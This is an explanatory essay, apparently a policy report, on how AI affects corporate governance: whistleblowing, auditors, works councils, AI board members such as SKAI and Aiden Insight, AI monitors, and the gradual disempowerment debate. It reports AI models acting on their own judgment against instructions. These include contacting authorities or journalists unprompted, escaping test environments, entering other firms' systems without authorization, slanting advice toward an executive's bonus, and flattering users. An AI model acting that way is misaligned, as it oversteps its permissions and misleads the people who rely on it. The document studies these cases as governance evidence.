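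These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for late-2026 models. Newer models don't necessarily refuse more often, though, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most responsive to the warnings. The models in *Loyalty Capture* that tilted their advice towards a chief executive's bonus complied more subtly. Neither study establishes whether current models would help to hide a loss or mislead an auditor.

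### Could AI replace the lost check?

An AI system that refused improper requests and reported wrongdoing could in some ways do better than employees, because it could read every file, would have no career to protect, and would not grow used to bad practice. In tests described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model often contacted the authorities or journalists when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. In one scenario, it reported a drug company for falsifying clinical trial data. Anthropic warned that a model could make such reports based on incomplete or misleading information.

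False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an AI system reads a million documents a year, ten of which reveal a fraud. If it flags all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent documents, it produces about 1,010 reports, of which only 1% are correct. Sending them all to the police would harm innocent people, and the police would soon ignore the reports. A firm would need somebody to sort through them first, and the check would depend on who that person was and whom they worked for.

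Whether AI staff would restrain a chief executive would also depend on who controlled their settings. A model's developer trains it to refuse some requests. The firm that uses it then writes its standing instructions, decides which files it can read and where its reports go, and can switch to another model. A chief executive who directs the people managing these settings could turn off most of what might restrain her. If she dismisses an accountant who refuses an order, there is still a witness outside the firm, but changing a setting may leave only a log entry, which is useful only if somebody else reads it.

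Having many AI agents does not solve this. The calculation about reporting depends on each person deciding independently, but 1,000 copies of one model with the same instructions may all overlook the same fraud. Using models from different developers would help if no single executive could change the instructions for all of them.

A board committee could control the reporting settings, and an outside auditor could receive a record of every change. A supplier could also prevent customers from turning off some of the AI's refusals. That would limit a lender's chief executive, but it would give the supplier a say in how its customers run their businesses, and it wouldn't limit the supplier's own executives. An AI company that trains its own model could train it to overlook what the company's leaders do, so it would need outside checks.

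The incidents of summer 2026 are another reason for caution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, without being asked, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got beyond their test environments, and some entered other companies' systems without authorization. A model that acts against its instructions is a useful check only if it does so for good reasons, and companies have an understandable interest in training models never to do so.

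### Legal protection for employees who speak up

Until AI can fill this role, it matters whether employees can speak up without losing their jobs or savings. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue for a federal law. US law usually protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

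Proving retaliation is difficult too. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Coworkers who can't tell which account is true may keep quiet.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of the largest AI developers who warn of dangers. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the danger could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so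 an engineer on another team who comes across a problem may have no protection. If a company automates its safety testing, fewer of its employees will qualify.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but also covered contractors. Covering contractors matters in automated firms, where they may be among the few people who still see how the systems work. Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but say they don't fully address the pressures on AI staff.

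### Works councils

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can influence a technology before the firm introduces it, while whistleblower laws protect individuals after they have spoken up. German law gives works councils some of the strongest rights to do this. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and courts interpret this requirement broadly. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The employer must also consult the council on plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense to help assess the system.

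These rights are weaker when AI replaces people than when it is used to monitor them. In a major reorganization, a council can usually insist on compensation for those who lose their jobs, but it can't veto the reorganization. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it voluntarily through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it.

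A council's resources also depend on the number of employees. At a German company with 1,000 employees, staff can elect a council of 13, and the company must release three members from their normal work to serve full-time. At a company with 150 employees, the council has seven seats and no right to a full-time member. The law provides for no council at a company with fewer than five permanent employees. A company that automates most of its work can therefore legally escape this check, even if its revenue grows. The council would not represent executives if AI replaced them, because they are outside its remit.

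### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can still do its work if a firm replaces its staff with AI. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that includes outside audits. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

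*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post from December 2026, says that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

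Auditors may hesitate to criticize a company that pays them. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded by requiring a committee of independent directors, not the executives, to appoint and oversee a listed company's auditor. The AI accord similarly has auditors report to a board committee. This helps only if the committee is truly independent, which is harder to ensure at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors.

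The accord's audits are also limited to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to whether models break into systems they should not enter. A model that faithfully carried out a chief executive's order to mislead the board might pass. To catch that, auditors would need to see what executives ask the model to do, using records the executives cannot edit. Auditors would also lose a useful source of information if there were no employees left to interview.

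Lawmakers have proposed giving outsiders more power over AI companies. California's plans include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator able to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The regulator would not depend on the company for its fee, and executives could not dismiss it. But it would still need to learn what was happening inside the company, and so far regulators have often learned that from employees.

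## Proposals to put AI on boards and in executive posts

If few employees are left to tell the directors what executives are doing, the directors may want an AI system of their own. Some companies have already given AI programs seats at board meetings, votes and the title of chief executive. How much these programs decide depends less on their titles than on what information they receive, what they output and who can overrule them.

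### Briefing and observing the board

The most modest proposal is a program that helps directors prepare for meetings. It typically takes management's meeting papers and returns summaries, comparisons and questions, all of which directors can ignore. IoD's *Can AI run a business?* reported that Lloyds Banking Group had added an AI "board bot" to its boardroom, believed to be a first for a FTSE 100 company.

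An AI tool that processes board papers can save directors a lot of time. A director who spends two minutes on each page of a 300-page board pack needs ten hours. The tool can also flag when this year's forecast contradicts last year's. But if it is given only management's papers, it cannot report a problem that management left out of them.

In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer position for an AI called Aiden Insight. An observer attends meetings and contributes without voting. IHC (2024) said Aiden would analyze business and market data, assess risks, and monitor ethics and compliance. A year later, IHC (2025) reported that Aiden combined financial data from all the group's subsidiaries and that executives had adopted its recommendations.

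Aiden's independence is doubtful. It also writes reports and carries out tasks for the executives, and IHC's 2025 statement quotes the program's description of itself as "a C-level AI", which would place it among the executives the board supervises. Its current developer, Aleria, was developed within IHC, according to The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026). IHC reported that a later version, Aiden Insight 2.0, recommended using its insights throughout the company's governance through Aleria's software. The same recommendation from a human consultant would look like a sales pitch. A board decision that followed Aiden's recommendations against the chief executive's wishes would be better evidence of its influence.

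### A vote on the board

In 2014, the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL would join its board. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reported that VITAL had full voting power on investments but called it "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations the human directors weighed. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, told Nikkei in 2017 that VITAL had observer status and that the board had agreed not to invest without its support. That rule amounted to a veto, which is stronger than one vote among six, but the human directors had made the rule and could drop it.

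In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund holds state-owned companies in oil, railways, energy and telecoms, and the government is its only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described SKAI as an independent member with voting rights that analyzes regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

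According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI told the board at its first meeting that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, to 721 billion tenge, and would comfortably exceed the year's target. This was routine information that a finance department could have supplied. The published figures for the previous year also look wrong, since they list 516 producers but only 414 contracts. The mistake could be SKAI's or the press office's.

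Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in 2025. The board decides by simple majority and had seven human members at the end of that year. Leaving aside any casting vote for the chairman, an eighth vote can block a proposal only if the seven people split 4 to 3 in favor, and it cannot pass a proposal that most of them oppose. If each person independently supported proposals 95% of the time, they would split 4 to 3 in favor about once in 280 decisions. The board considered 79 matters in 2025, so at that rate SKAI's vote could change the outcome about once every three and a half years, though its analysis could influence the other directors at every meeting.

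Official descriptions of SKAI have since become more modest. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, and the four independent members are all people. SKAI is not on the audit committee or the nominations and pay committee. A 2026 draft share prospectus for Kazakhstan's national railway, published on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". IT specialists whom Fergana consulted dismissed the appointment as "a publicity stunt", though one thought a system trained on well-organized data could be useful.

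SKAI may matter more outside the boardroom than in it. More than 35 AI agents already work on the fund's hiring, finance, procurement and investments through the SKAI Assistant platform, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. The fund plans to extend them to its portfolio companies and wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. Management may then prepare proposals with the same family of tools that analyzes them for the board, which would weaken the separation between proposing and monitoring that Fama and Jensen thought protects owners.

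### Voting on behalf of shareholders

AI already plays a part in some shareholder votes. Many investment funds rely on recommendations from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, when voting their clients' shares, including in elections of directors. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both advisers with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ for its US votes. The bank called this an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026).

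*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) explains that Proxy IQ analyzes data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The managers can therefore disagree, but they may not have much time to do so. If each meeting has ten questions, spending ten minutes on every recommendation would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Managers will probably accept most routine recommendations and study only the disputed ones, so the way the system sorts the two would largely determine which recommendations they study.

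It also matters who sets the voting policy. In 2022, both proxy advisers told JPMorgan's shareholders to vote against the bank's executive pay, which included a special award worth about $50 million for its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. More than two thirds did, though the vote was not binding. Fortune (2026) connected the bank's break with the advisers to a wider campaign against them, including an order from President Trump to investigate their influence. An in-house system may well serve the bank's clients better than the advisers did. But the bank also sells services to companies whose executives its funds vote on, and outsiders can't easily check whether this affects the recommendations.

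### An AI with the title of chief executive

In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon named a virtual person called Tang Yu "rotating CEO" of its main subsidiary. The listed parent kept its human chief executive. NetDragon (2024) credited Tang Yu and other "AI employees" with processing over 300,000 approval forms, sending nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and mentoring more than 40,000 colleagues a year. NetDragon has only several thousand employees, so the last figure presumably counts many people more than once.

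This is administrative work, but it can involve a good deal of power. A program that approves expenses and evaluates staff affects many employees, even if it never decides which games to make. NetDragon's account doesn't include how often Tang Yu refused a form or whether staff could appeal. The announcement came with an award for "China's Best Virtual Employee" and promoted NetDragon's own technology, so it is weak evidence that an AI ran the company.

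| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing tool | Board papers | Summaries and questions | Any director, by ignoring it |
| Aiden Insight (observer) | Company and market data | Risk assessments and recommendations | The board and executives |
| VITAL (announced as a voting member) | Data on life-science companies | Investment recommendations | The human directors, by changing their rule |
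| SKAI (voting member) | Board records, regulations and portfolio data | Analysis and one vote | A majority of directors; the government can remove it |
| Proxy IQ (shareholder voting) | Data on annual meetings | Voting recommendations | Portfolio managers |
| Tang Yu (executive title) | Forms, tasks and staff data | Approvals, reminders and evaluations | NetDragon's human management |

### Who may be a director

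Delaware requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), so an AI on the board of a Delaware company could not cast a valid vote. In the UK, at least one director must be a natural person, and the others may be companies. An AI cannot be a director there because it is not a legal person, but a company that runs an AI could take a seat and vote as the AI recommends. A 2015 law would ban most such corporate directors, though successive governments put off bringing the ban into force.

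Kazakhstan's rule is as strict as Delaware's. Article 54 of the country's law *On joint stock companies* allows only individuals to be directors and bars them from transferring their functions to others. When an association of minority shareholders questioned SKAI's appointment, the fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, pointed out that the special law determines who elects the directors but does not change the general rule on who can be one. Ospanov examined whether someone could challenge the board's later decisions, but did not dispute the appointment.

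The board often votes by absentee ballot, which SKAI cannot sign. Ospanov asks whether somebody else would sign for it, which a court might treat as a forbidden transfer of the director's functions, or whether SKAI's vote would not count towards the quorum. SKAI must already have taken part in at least one absentee vote, because it took part in six meetings and the board met in person only five times in all of 2025.

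Few people could bring such a challenge. The company law gives that right to shareholders and to directors who were absent or voted against the decision. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from one of those directors. Investors can still lose money if a court annuls a decision, so Ospanov advises those doing business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation.

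### What directors can delegate, and who is liable

A board can let AI make decisions without giving it a seat. Delaware directors can delegate much of a company's business to executives and committees, and they can set rules under which software acts. They cannot give up their central responsibilities, such as overseeing management, and must be able to take back the powers they delegate. UK directors must exercise independent judgment, so they may take an AI's advice but should not agree in advance to follow it.

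Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The law describes these experts as persons, and it is uncertain whether directors could claim the same protection for relying on an AI directly. They would be safer relying on a qualified person who had used the AI and checked its work.

Adding an AI to a board adds a vote without adding a director who can be held liable for it. If SKAI votes for a disastrous investment, nobody can sue it or disqualify it as a director. The human directors remain responsible for their own votes, and a supplier may be liable under its contract if the software was defective.

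The risk of liability could also lead directors to heed an AI monitor. Most large Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they cannot exempt them for bad faith, which includes consciously ignoring signs that the company is breaking the law. An AI's written warning would be evidence that the directors knew of such signs. That would give them a good reason to act on the warning, but also a reason not to install a system that produces many warnings, and they might prefer one with narrow instructions.

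### Arguments for and against AI directors

The case for AI directors starts from the weaknesses of human directors. In *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that part-time directors have too little time and information, and that companies should be able to hire a firm to serve as their board. Their proposal was not about AI, but it suggests a way around the problem of liability, because the firm could use AI to read the company's records and would itself be answerable in court. This works only if the firm has enough money or insurance to pay claims, since a shell company could accept liability without being able to pay.

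Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche, in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), objected that enthusiasts compare imperfect people with perfect machines. Someone has to choose the technology, its data and its goals, and if executives do, their conflict of interest with the owners reappears in the software. This objection doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because a better model will more effectively pursue the goals the executives gave it.

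Another objection is that several copies of one model would not make up a board. Martin Petrin predicted in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019) that a single program could take over all the directors' roles and eventually merge the board with management. This might make decisions faster, but nobody would be left to ratify or monitor them from a different position. Boards also have to decide a company's aims when its owners disagree, and skill at analysis doesn't give a program the authority to do that.

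Supporters can answer that these are reasons to change the law rather than to keep AI out. Kole (2024), in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, saw Aiden's appointment as a potential turning point for regulators as well as boards. New rules could specify who is accountable for an AI member and who may change its settings. Even then, giving the AI a vote would add little, because an AI monitor with access to records and a right to address the board could do most of the useful work without one, and the directors' liability would stay clear.

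### An experiment with seven boards

Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School tested whether AI agents can deliberate as well as directors. Stern's *Aye, robot* reports that six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots received the same agenda for a two-hour meeting about a business issue, and that the AI agents performed better.

One AI board is a small sample, since a board no better than a typical human one would still have had a one in seven chance of ranking first. Running the simulation many times would show how much the AI board's quality varies. Nobody carried out the decisions either, so the scores reflect a judgment of how the boards deliberated. A group of chatbots that covers every agenda item in fluent prose may do especially well on such a test.

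The exercise is also better evidence about advising than about monitoring. The boards worked from a prepared case, whereas a real board must find out whether its chief executive has left something out. A fairer test of monitoring would have someone play an executive who has a bonus at stake, hides a loss in the files and answers the board's questions. The measures would be how many boards found the loss and how many accused an executive who, in other runs, was honest.

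INSEAD also mentions a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. This is a low standard, because the AI has to outperform only the weakest director on a board. Chief executives are also not neutral judges of directors, because the board can dismiss them.

### Would AI watch executives better than people do?

An AI monitor has advantages over a part-time human director. It can compare every invoice with every contract, and its findings are not influenced by hopes of another board seat or friendship with the chief executive. But executives may control its settings and its access to files. They may also decide whether to renew the supplier's contract, which gives the supplier an incentive to please them, much like a director's career concerns.

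The chance that a monitor stops a problem can be written as

d × m × r,

where d is the chance that the monitor can see the evidence, m the chance that it recognizes the problem, and r the chance that its warning reaches somebody willing and able to act. Suppose management gives an AI half of the relevant records (d = 0.5), the AI recognizes 95% of the problems it can see, and the chief executive's office passes on half of its warnings. It then stops about 24% of problems. An internal auditor who recognizes only 40% of problems, but can see 80% of the evidence and gets 90% of warnings to the audit committee, stops about 29%.

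A perfect model would raise the AI's figure only to 25%. With the existing model, sending the AI's warnings straight to the committee, so that 90% get through, would raise it to 43%. Also giving the AI direct access to 90% of the records would raise it to 77%. The calculation still overstates how well the first arrangement works, because it treats missing records as random, when an executive who wants to hide something will withhold the records that reveal it.

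The company may therefore do better to spend its AI budget on giving the AI more access than on a more advanced model. Even a monitor with good access will still miss some things, since executives can discuss a plan in person. Ferreira and Li's model also suggests that giving directors better AI may not restore their control over a chief executive who has her own AI.

### Conditions for an independent AI monitor

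Independent directors or shareholders should choose the monitor, pay for it from a separate budget and be the only people who can replace it or change its instructions. A chief executive may need to propose changes, for example when the company buys a business with different accounting systems, but the audit committee should approve them. SKAI partly meets this condition because the shareholder appointed it, but the shareholder is a government whose prime minister also chairs the board. SKAI can therefore hardly act as an independent check on the government.

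The monitor should also read the accounting system, contracts and payment records directly, without waiting for management to report on them, and compare them with outside evidence such as bank statements. SKAI runs on a computer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies the fund owns. This keeps the data in Kazakhstan, which was one of the fund's aims, but it gives control of the computer to a company that the board is supposed to oversee. An outside host would be more independent but would create a new risk of leaks.

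Giving the board a separate copy of management's model would guard against executives who tamper with the settings, but the copy would miss the same problems as the original. To catch those problems, the board would need a model from another developer or people who check a sample of cases by hand.

Somebody outside management should keep a log of what the monitor read, which warnings it gave and who changed its settings. The log should also record files that the monitor requested but did not get, since a refusal may reveal more than anything in the files it received. The committee could test the arrangement by planting a few false transactions and checking whether a warning about them reaches the committee.

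A named person, such as the chair of the audit committee, should be accountable for what happens to the AI monitor's advice. That person would need enough staff to investigate warnings, the power to question executives, and a duty to record why the committee dismissed any serious warning. Without enough staff, they would become another person signing off on output that nobody has checked.

These conditions are hardest to meet at a company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg could choose the directors who would choose the monitor. If the other shareholders elected the committee that runs the monitor, they would have a source of information he does not control, but they would still lack the votes to act on its findings.

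## Whether executives and owners keep control or lose it too

An independent AI monitor makes sense if executives hold power that somebody should check. But according to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, executives and owners may eventually have little power.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors introduced the hypothesis in 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes it as a slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state, in which institutions gradually stop serving human interests as AI overtakes human experts in one field after another. Applied to firms, the argument has four premises:

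1. Firms serve people partly because they need them. An employer pays its staff and listens to them because they could take their work elsewhere.
2. AI removes this need by doing the same work as well or better for less money.
3. Competition rewards the firms that hand over the most. A firm that waits for a person's approval loses business to one that doesn't wait.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

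If all four hold, people lose influence over firms even though no AI has seized power and nobody planned it.

The first premise fits employees much better than owners. A lender needs its loan officers' work, but most of its shareholders do nothing for it. Many bought their shares from other investors, so the lender never received their money. Shareholders have influence because the law lets them elect the directors. That influence doesn't depend on their work, so the argument needs a further step to show how AI would weaken it. Executives are in between, since their power comes partly from what they know and partly from their positions.

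Jedlička objects mainly to the fourth premise, because Kulveit and co-authors include feedback that makes the losses worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as protest and political conflict. Automation weakens this resistance inside firms because fewer employees are left to refuse or report an order. But customers, voters and lawmakers can resist from outside, and Jedlička expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before it arrives.

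Even without such resistance, people could lose influence in two ways. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes cases where a few actors gain power at everyone else's expense from cases where every actor loses power at once, as nations do in an endless arms race.

### Control gathers at the top

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how AI could replace a firm's employees from the most junior up. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The firm first hires fewer entry-level employees, then none. As the agents improve, its managers direct more agents than people, and the firm uses a recession or a bad quarter to dismiss the remaining junior employees. It then dismisses managers at successively higher levels, until only the top executives are left to direct the agents.

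The recent fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI fits the first step, but it doesn't show that the others will follow. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and skeptical investors to slow the process. They also point out that top executives would naturally stop it at their own level, because they make the decision. If they do, everyone below the top loses control to executives and owners.

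Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, studies how a tiny group could use AI to seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes a slower route to a similar result, in which the people who own capital and control AI let markets run their course and everyone else loses influence. A chief executive could become the only person with any say in her firm without planning to.

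### Executives may lose control before owners do

In a further stage of Drago and Laine's account, some firms' boards replace the executives too, because they find that the best AI systems manage the company better. Drago and Laine call this the most speculative part, since people may keep an advantage in long-term planning, taste and local knowledge.

Shareholders could push a board to let AI make the firm's main decisions. Suppose two rivals each earn $500 million a year, and investors value both at 20 times earnings, or $10 billion. One lets AI make its main decisions, which raises its profit to $550 million and its value to $11 billion. An investor who buys 5% of the other firm for $500 million gains $50 million if that firm makes the same change with the same result. That gain makes a campaign for the change worthwhile for this investor, though most shareholders own too little to justify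 one.

Expectations alone might have the same effect. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If investors believe AI-run firms will win, they will give those firms cheaper finance, which could help the firms win even if AI manages no better than people do.

In both cases, executives lose control to AI because owners want them to. Competition and shareholder pressure may be enough to cause this, but they don't explain why owners would then lose control of the AI they chose.

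### How ownership could become an empty title

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply. In his scenario, some owners still serve as chief executives, but the role is "purely ceremonial". Owners provide no work, soldiers or officials, and their property consists of paper claims that the state enforces. A state at war could seize their companies. Until now, states that took people's property have suffered because people stopped working hard and investing, but AI agents would keep working under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

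Borretti's argument shows how much owners depend on the state, but competition between firms plays no part in it. In this scenario, owners first lose their companies to other people, and AI later displaces those people because states that let AI make military decisions defeat states that wait for their leaders to decide. The argument also requires that rich people have little political power, a claim Borretti calls the crux and doesn't expect to prove in one essay. As long as elections matter, a government that seized shares would anger the many voters whose pension funds hold them.

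*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) describes how owners could lose control in peacetime with their property rights intact. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. They lost that dominance within 100 to 200 years because most of the growth went to new businesses that other people had started.

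Millidge expects something similar if even a little of the new wealth goes to AI agents. If people lose 1% of their share of all capital in each round of investment and never regain any, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than 50% of new value in practice. If they kept 50% of their share in each round, it would fall to an eighth of its original size after three rounds.

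The result is very different if some wealth flows back to people, for instance through taxes. If people lose a fraction l of their own share in each round but recover a fraction r of what AI agents hold, their share settles at

r/(l + r).

With l = 1% and r = 4%, that is 80%. Davidson's more basic objection is that AI agents can't accumulate wealth unless people let them own it, and he sees no competitive pressure to let them. The aristocrats' decline doesn't settle this, because they lost out to industrialists, who were also people.

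Millidge also argues that owners could lose control even if AI owns nothing. Shareholders already have little control over human managers, and an AI management would have more information, work faster and be harder to understand. The owners might still receive most of the profits and keep formal authority over the firm but have little real authority.

### What an owner needs to stay in charge

Owners can control a firm they don't understand, at least to some extent. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant said that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. Another replied that companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests.

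Suppose a woman owns all of a freight company that has no employees. AI agents plan the routes, set the prices and hire the trucks in ways too complicated for anyone to understand. To keep control, she needs the agents to follow her instructions, even those they advise against. If she wants a $20 million dividend, they should pay it even if their forecasts favor building a warehouse. Obedient agents could still steer her, because her choice may depend on whether they emphasize an option's good or bad consequences.

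So she also needs information she can trust. Cash in the bank is easy to check, and a model from another developer could compare the accounts with customers' payments. Risks are harder to find. The agents could raise profits for five years by hiring trucks from careless operators, and accurate figures would not reveal the danger to her until there was a serious accident.

If a firm's AI agents ignore the owner's orders, she needs courts to enforce her ownership. A ruling helps only if someone outside the firm can carry it out, such as a bank that can freeze the firm's accounts or a data center that can cut off the agents' computing power.

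She also needs a workable way to switch suppliers. Suppose the company makes $30 million a year in profit and would have to stop work for four months to move to another developer's agents. Switching would then cost her $10 million in lost profit. Her current supplier could overcharge her by almost that much in total, or refuse to change something she dislikes, without giving her reason to leave. She could lower the cost of switching by keeping her own copy of the company's data and having a second supplier run a tenth of the routes.

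An owner who has all this can set the firm's goals, take its profits and close it down without understanding a single route. But each condition depends on the others. She won't go to court or switch suppliers unless she learns that something is wrong, and switching achieves little if every supplier's agents leave the same things out of their reports. If switching is the only thing she can't do, she loses control mainly to the people who run the supplier, which would concentrate power in fewer human hands rather than move it to AI.

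### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Davidson thinks obedient and truthful AI would keep at least some people in charge. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Their AI would warn them if they were about to lose power, and they could agree to prevent it. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

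Kulveit and co-authors disagree. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, defended the paper's claim that people would lose control even if every AI followed its instructions exactly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that people with obedient AI can still end up in a situation none of them wanted, so aligning each system is not enough to align the institution.

Two rival chief executives could end up in such a situation. Each can keep the final say over her firm's decisions or hand it to AI. Her result combines the firm's profit with the value she puts on deciding for herself:

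| What they do | Her result | Her rival's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the final say | 14 | 14 |
| Only she hands it over | 16 | 9 |
| Only her rival hands it over | 9 | 16 |
| Both hand it over | 10 | 10 |

She gets more by handing over decisions whatever her rival does, and an honest AI adviser would tell her so. Her rival's adviser would tell him the same, so both end up with 10 when they could have had 14.

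They could agree that both will keep the final say, and that if one breaks the agreement, the other will hand over decisions to AI for good. An executive who broke it would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year. That is worthwhile only for someone who values each year less than a third as much as the year before, so most would keep the agreement. But it would fail if one bad year could bankrupt a firm, if new competitors kept appearing, or if neither could see how the other made decisions. Competition law might also forbid it. Davidson's expectation that leaders will coordinate is therefore more convincing for a few governments and AI developers than for thousands of ordinary firms.

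Whether people keep control also depends largely on how much staying in charge puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Defenders of the hypothesis imagine one team that tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and another that adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. They expect the first team to win. Critics reply that the second team's AI can compete in the same way and still let its people decide what to do with the proceeds, so the condition is almost no disadvantage once the AI is reliable.

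A continuing cost of supervising AI can set a firm back much further than a one-time cost. A firm that spends 10% of its value once to make its AI reliable stays 10% smaller than an otherwise identical rival. If supervision instead lowers its growth from 10% to 8% a year, the firm is 31% smaller than that rival after 20 years and 60% smaller after 50. Approving every decision is probably a continuing cost. Setting the goals and keeping the power to replace the system may cost much less, which would favor owners over executives who want to make the decisions themselves.

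Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. Companies might sell AI that flatters users because users prefer it, and deceive themselves about doing so. Even the leaders of those companies might then have no truthful AI to warn them. In that case, the freight company's owner would have agents that did what she asked but no information she could trust.

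### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. People who hold this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting self-driving cars take over once statistics show the cars are safer.

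Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had advocated human control in many public remarks and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

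Executives at rival companies argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

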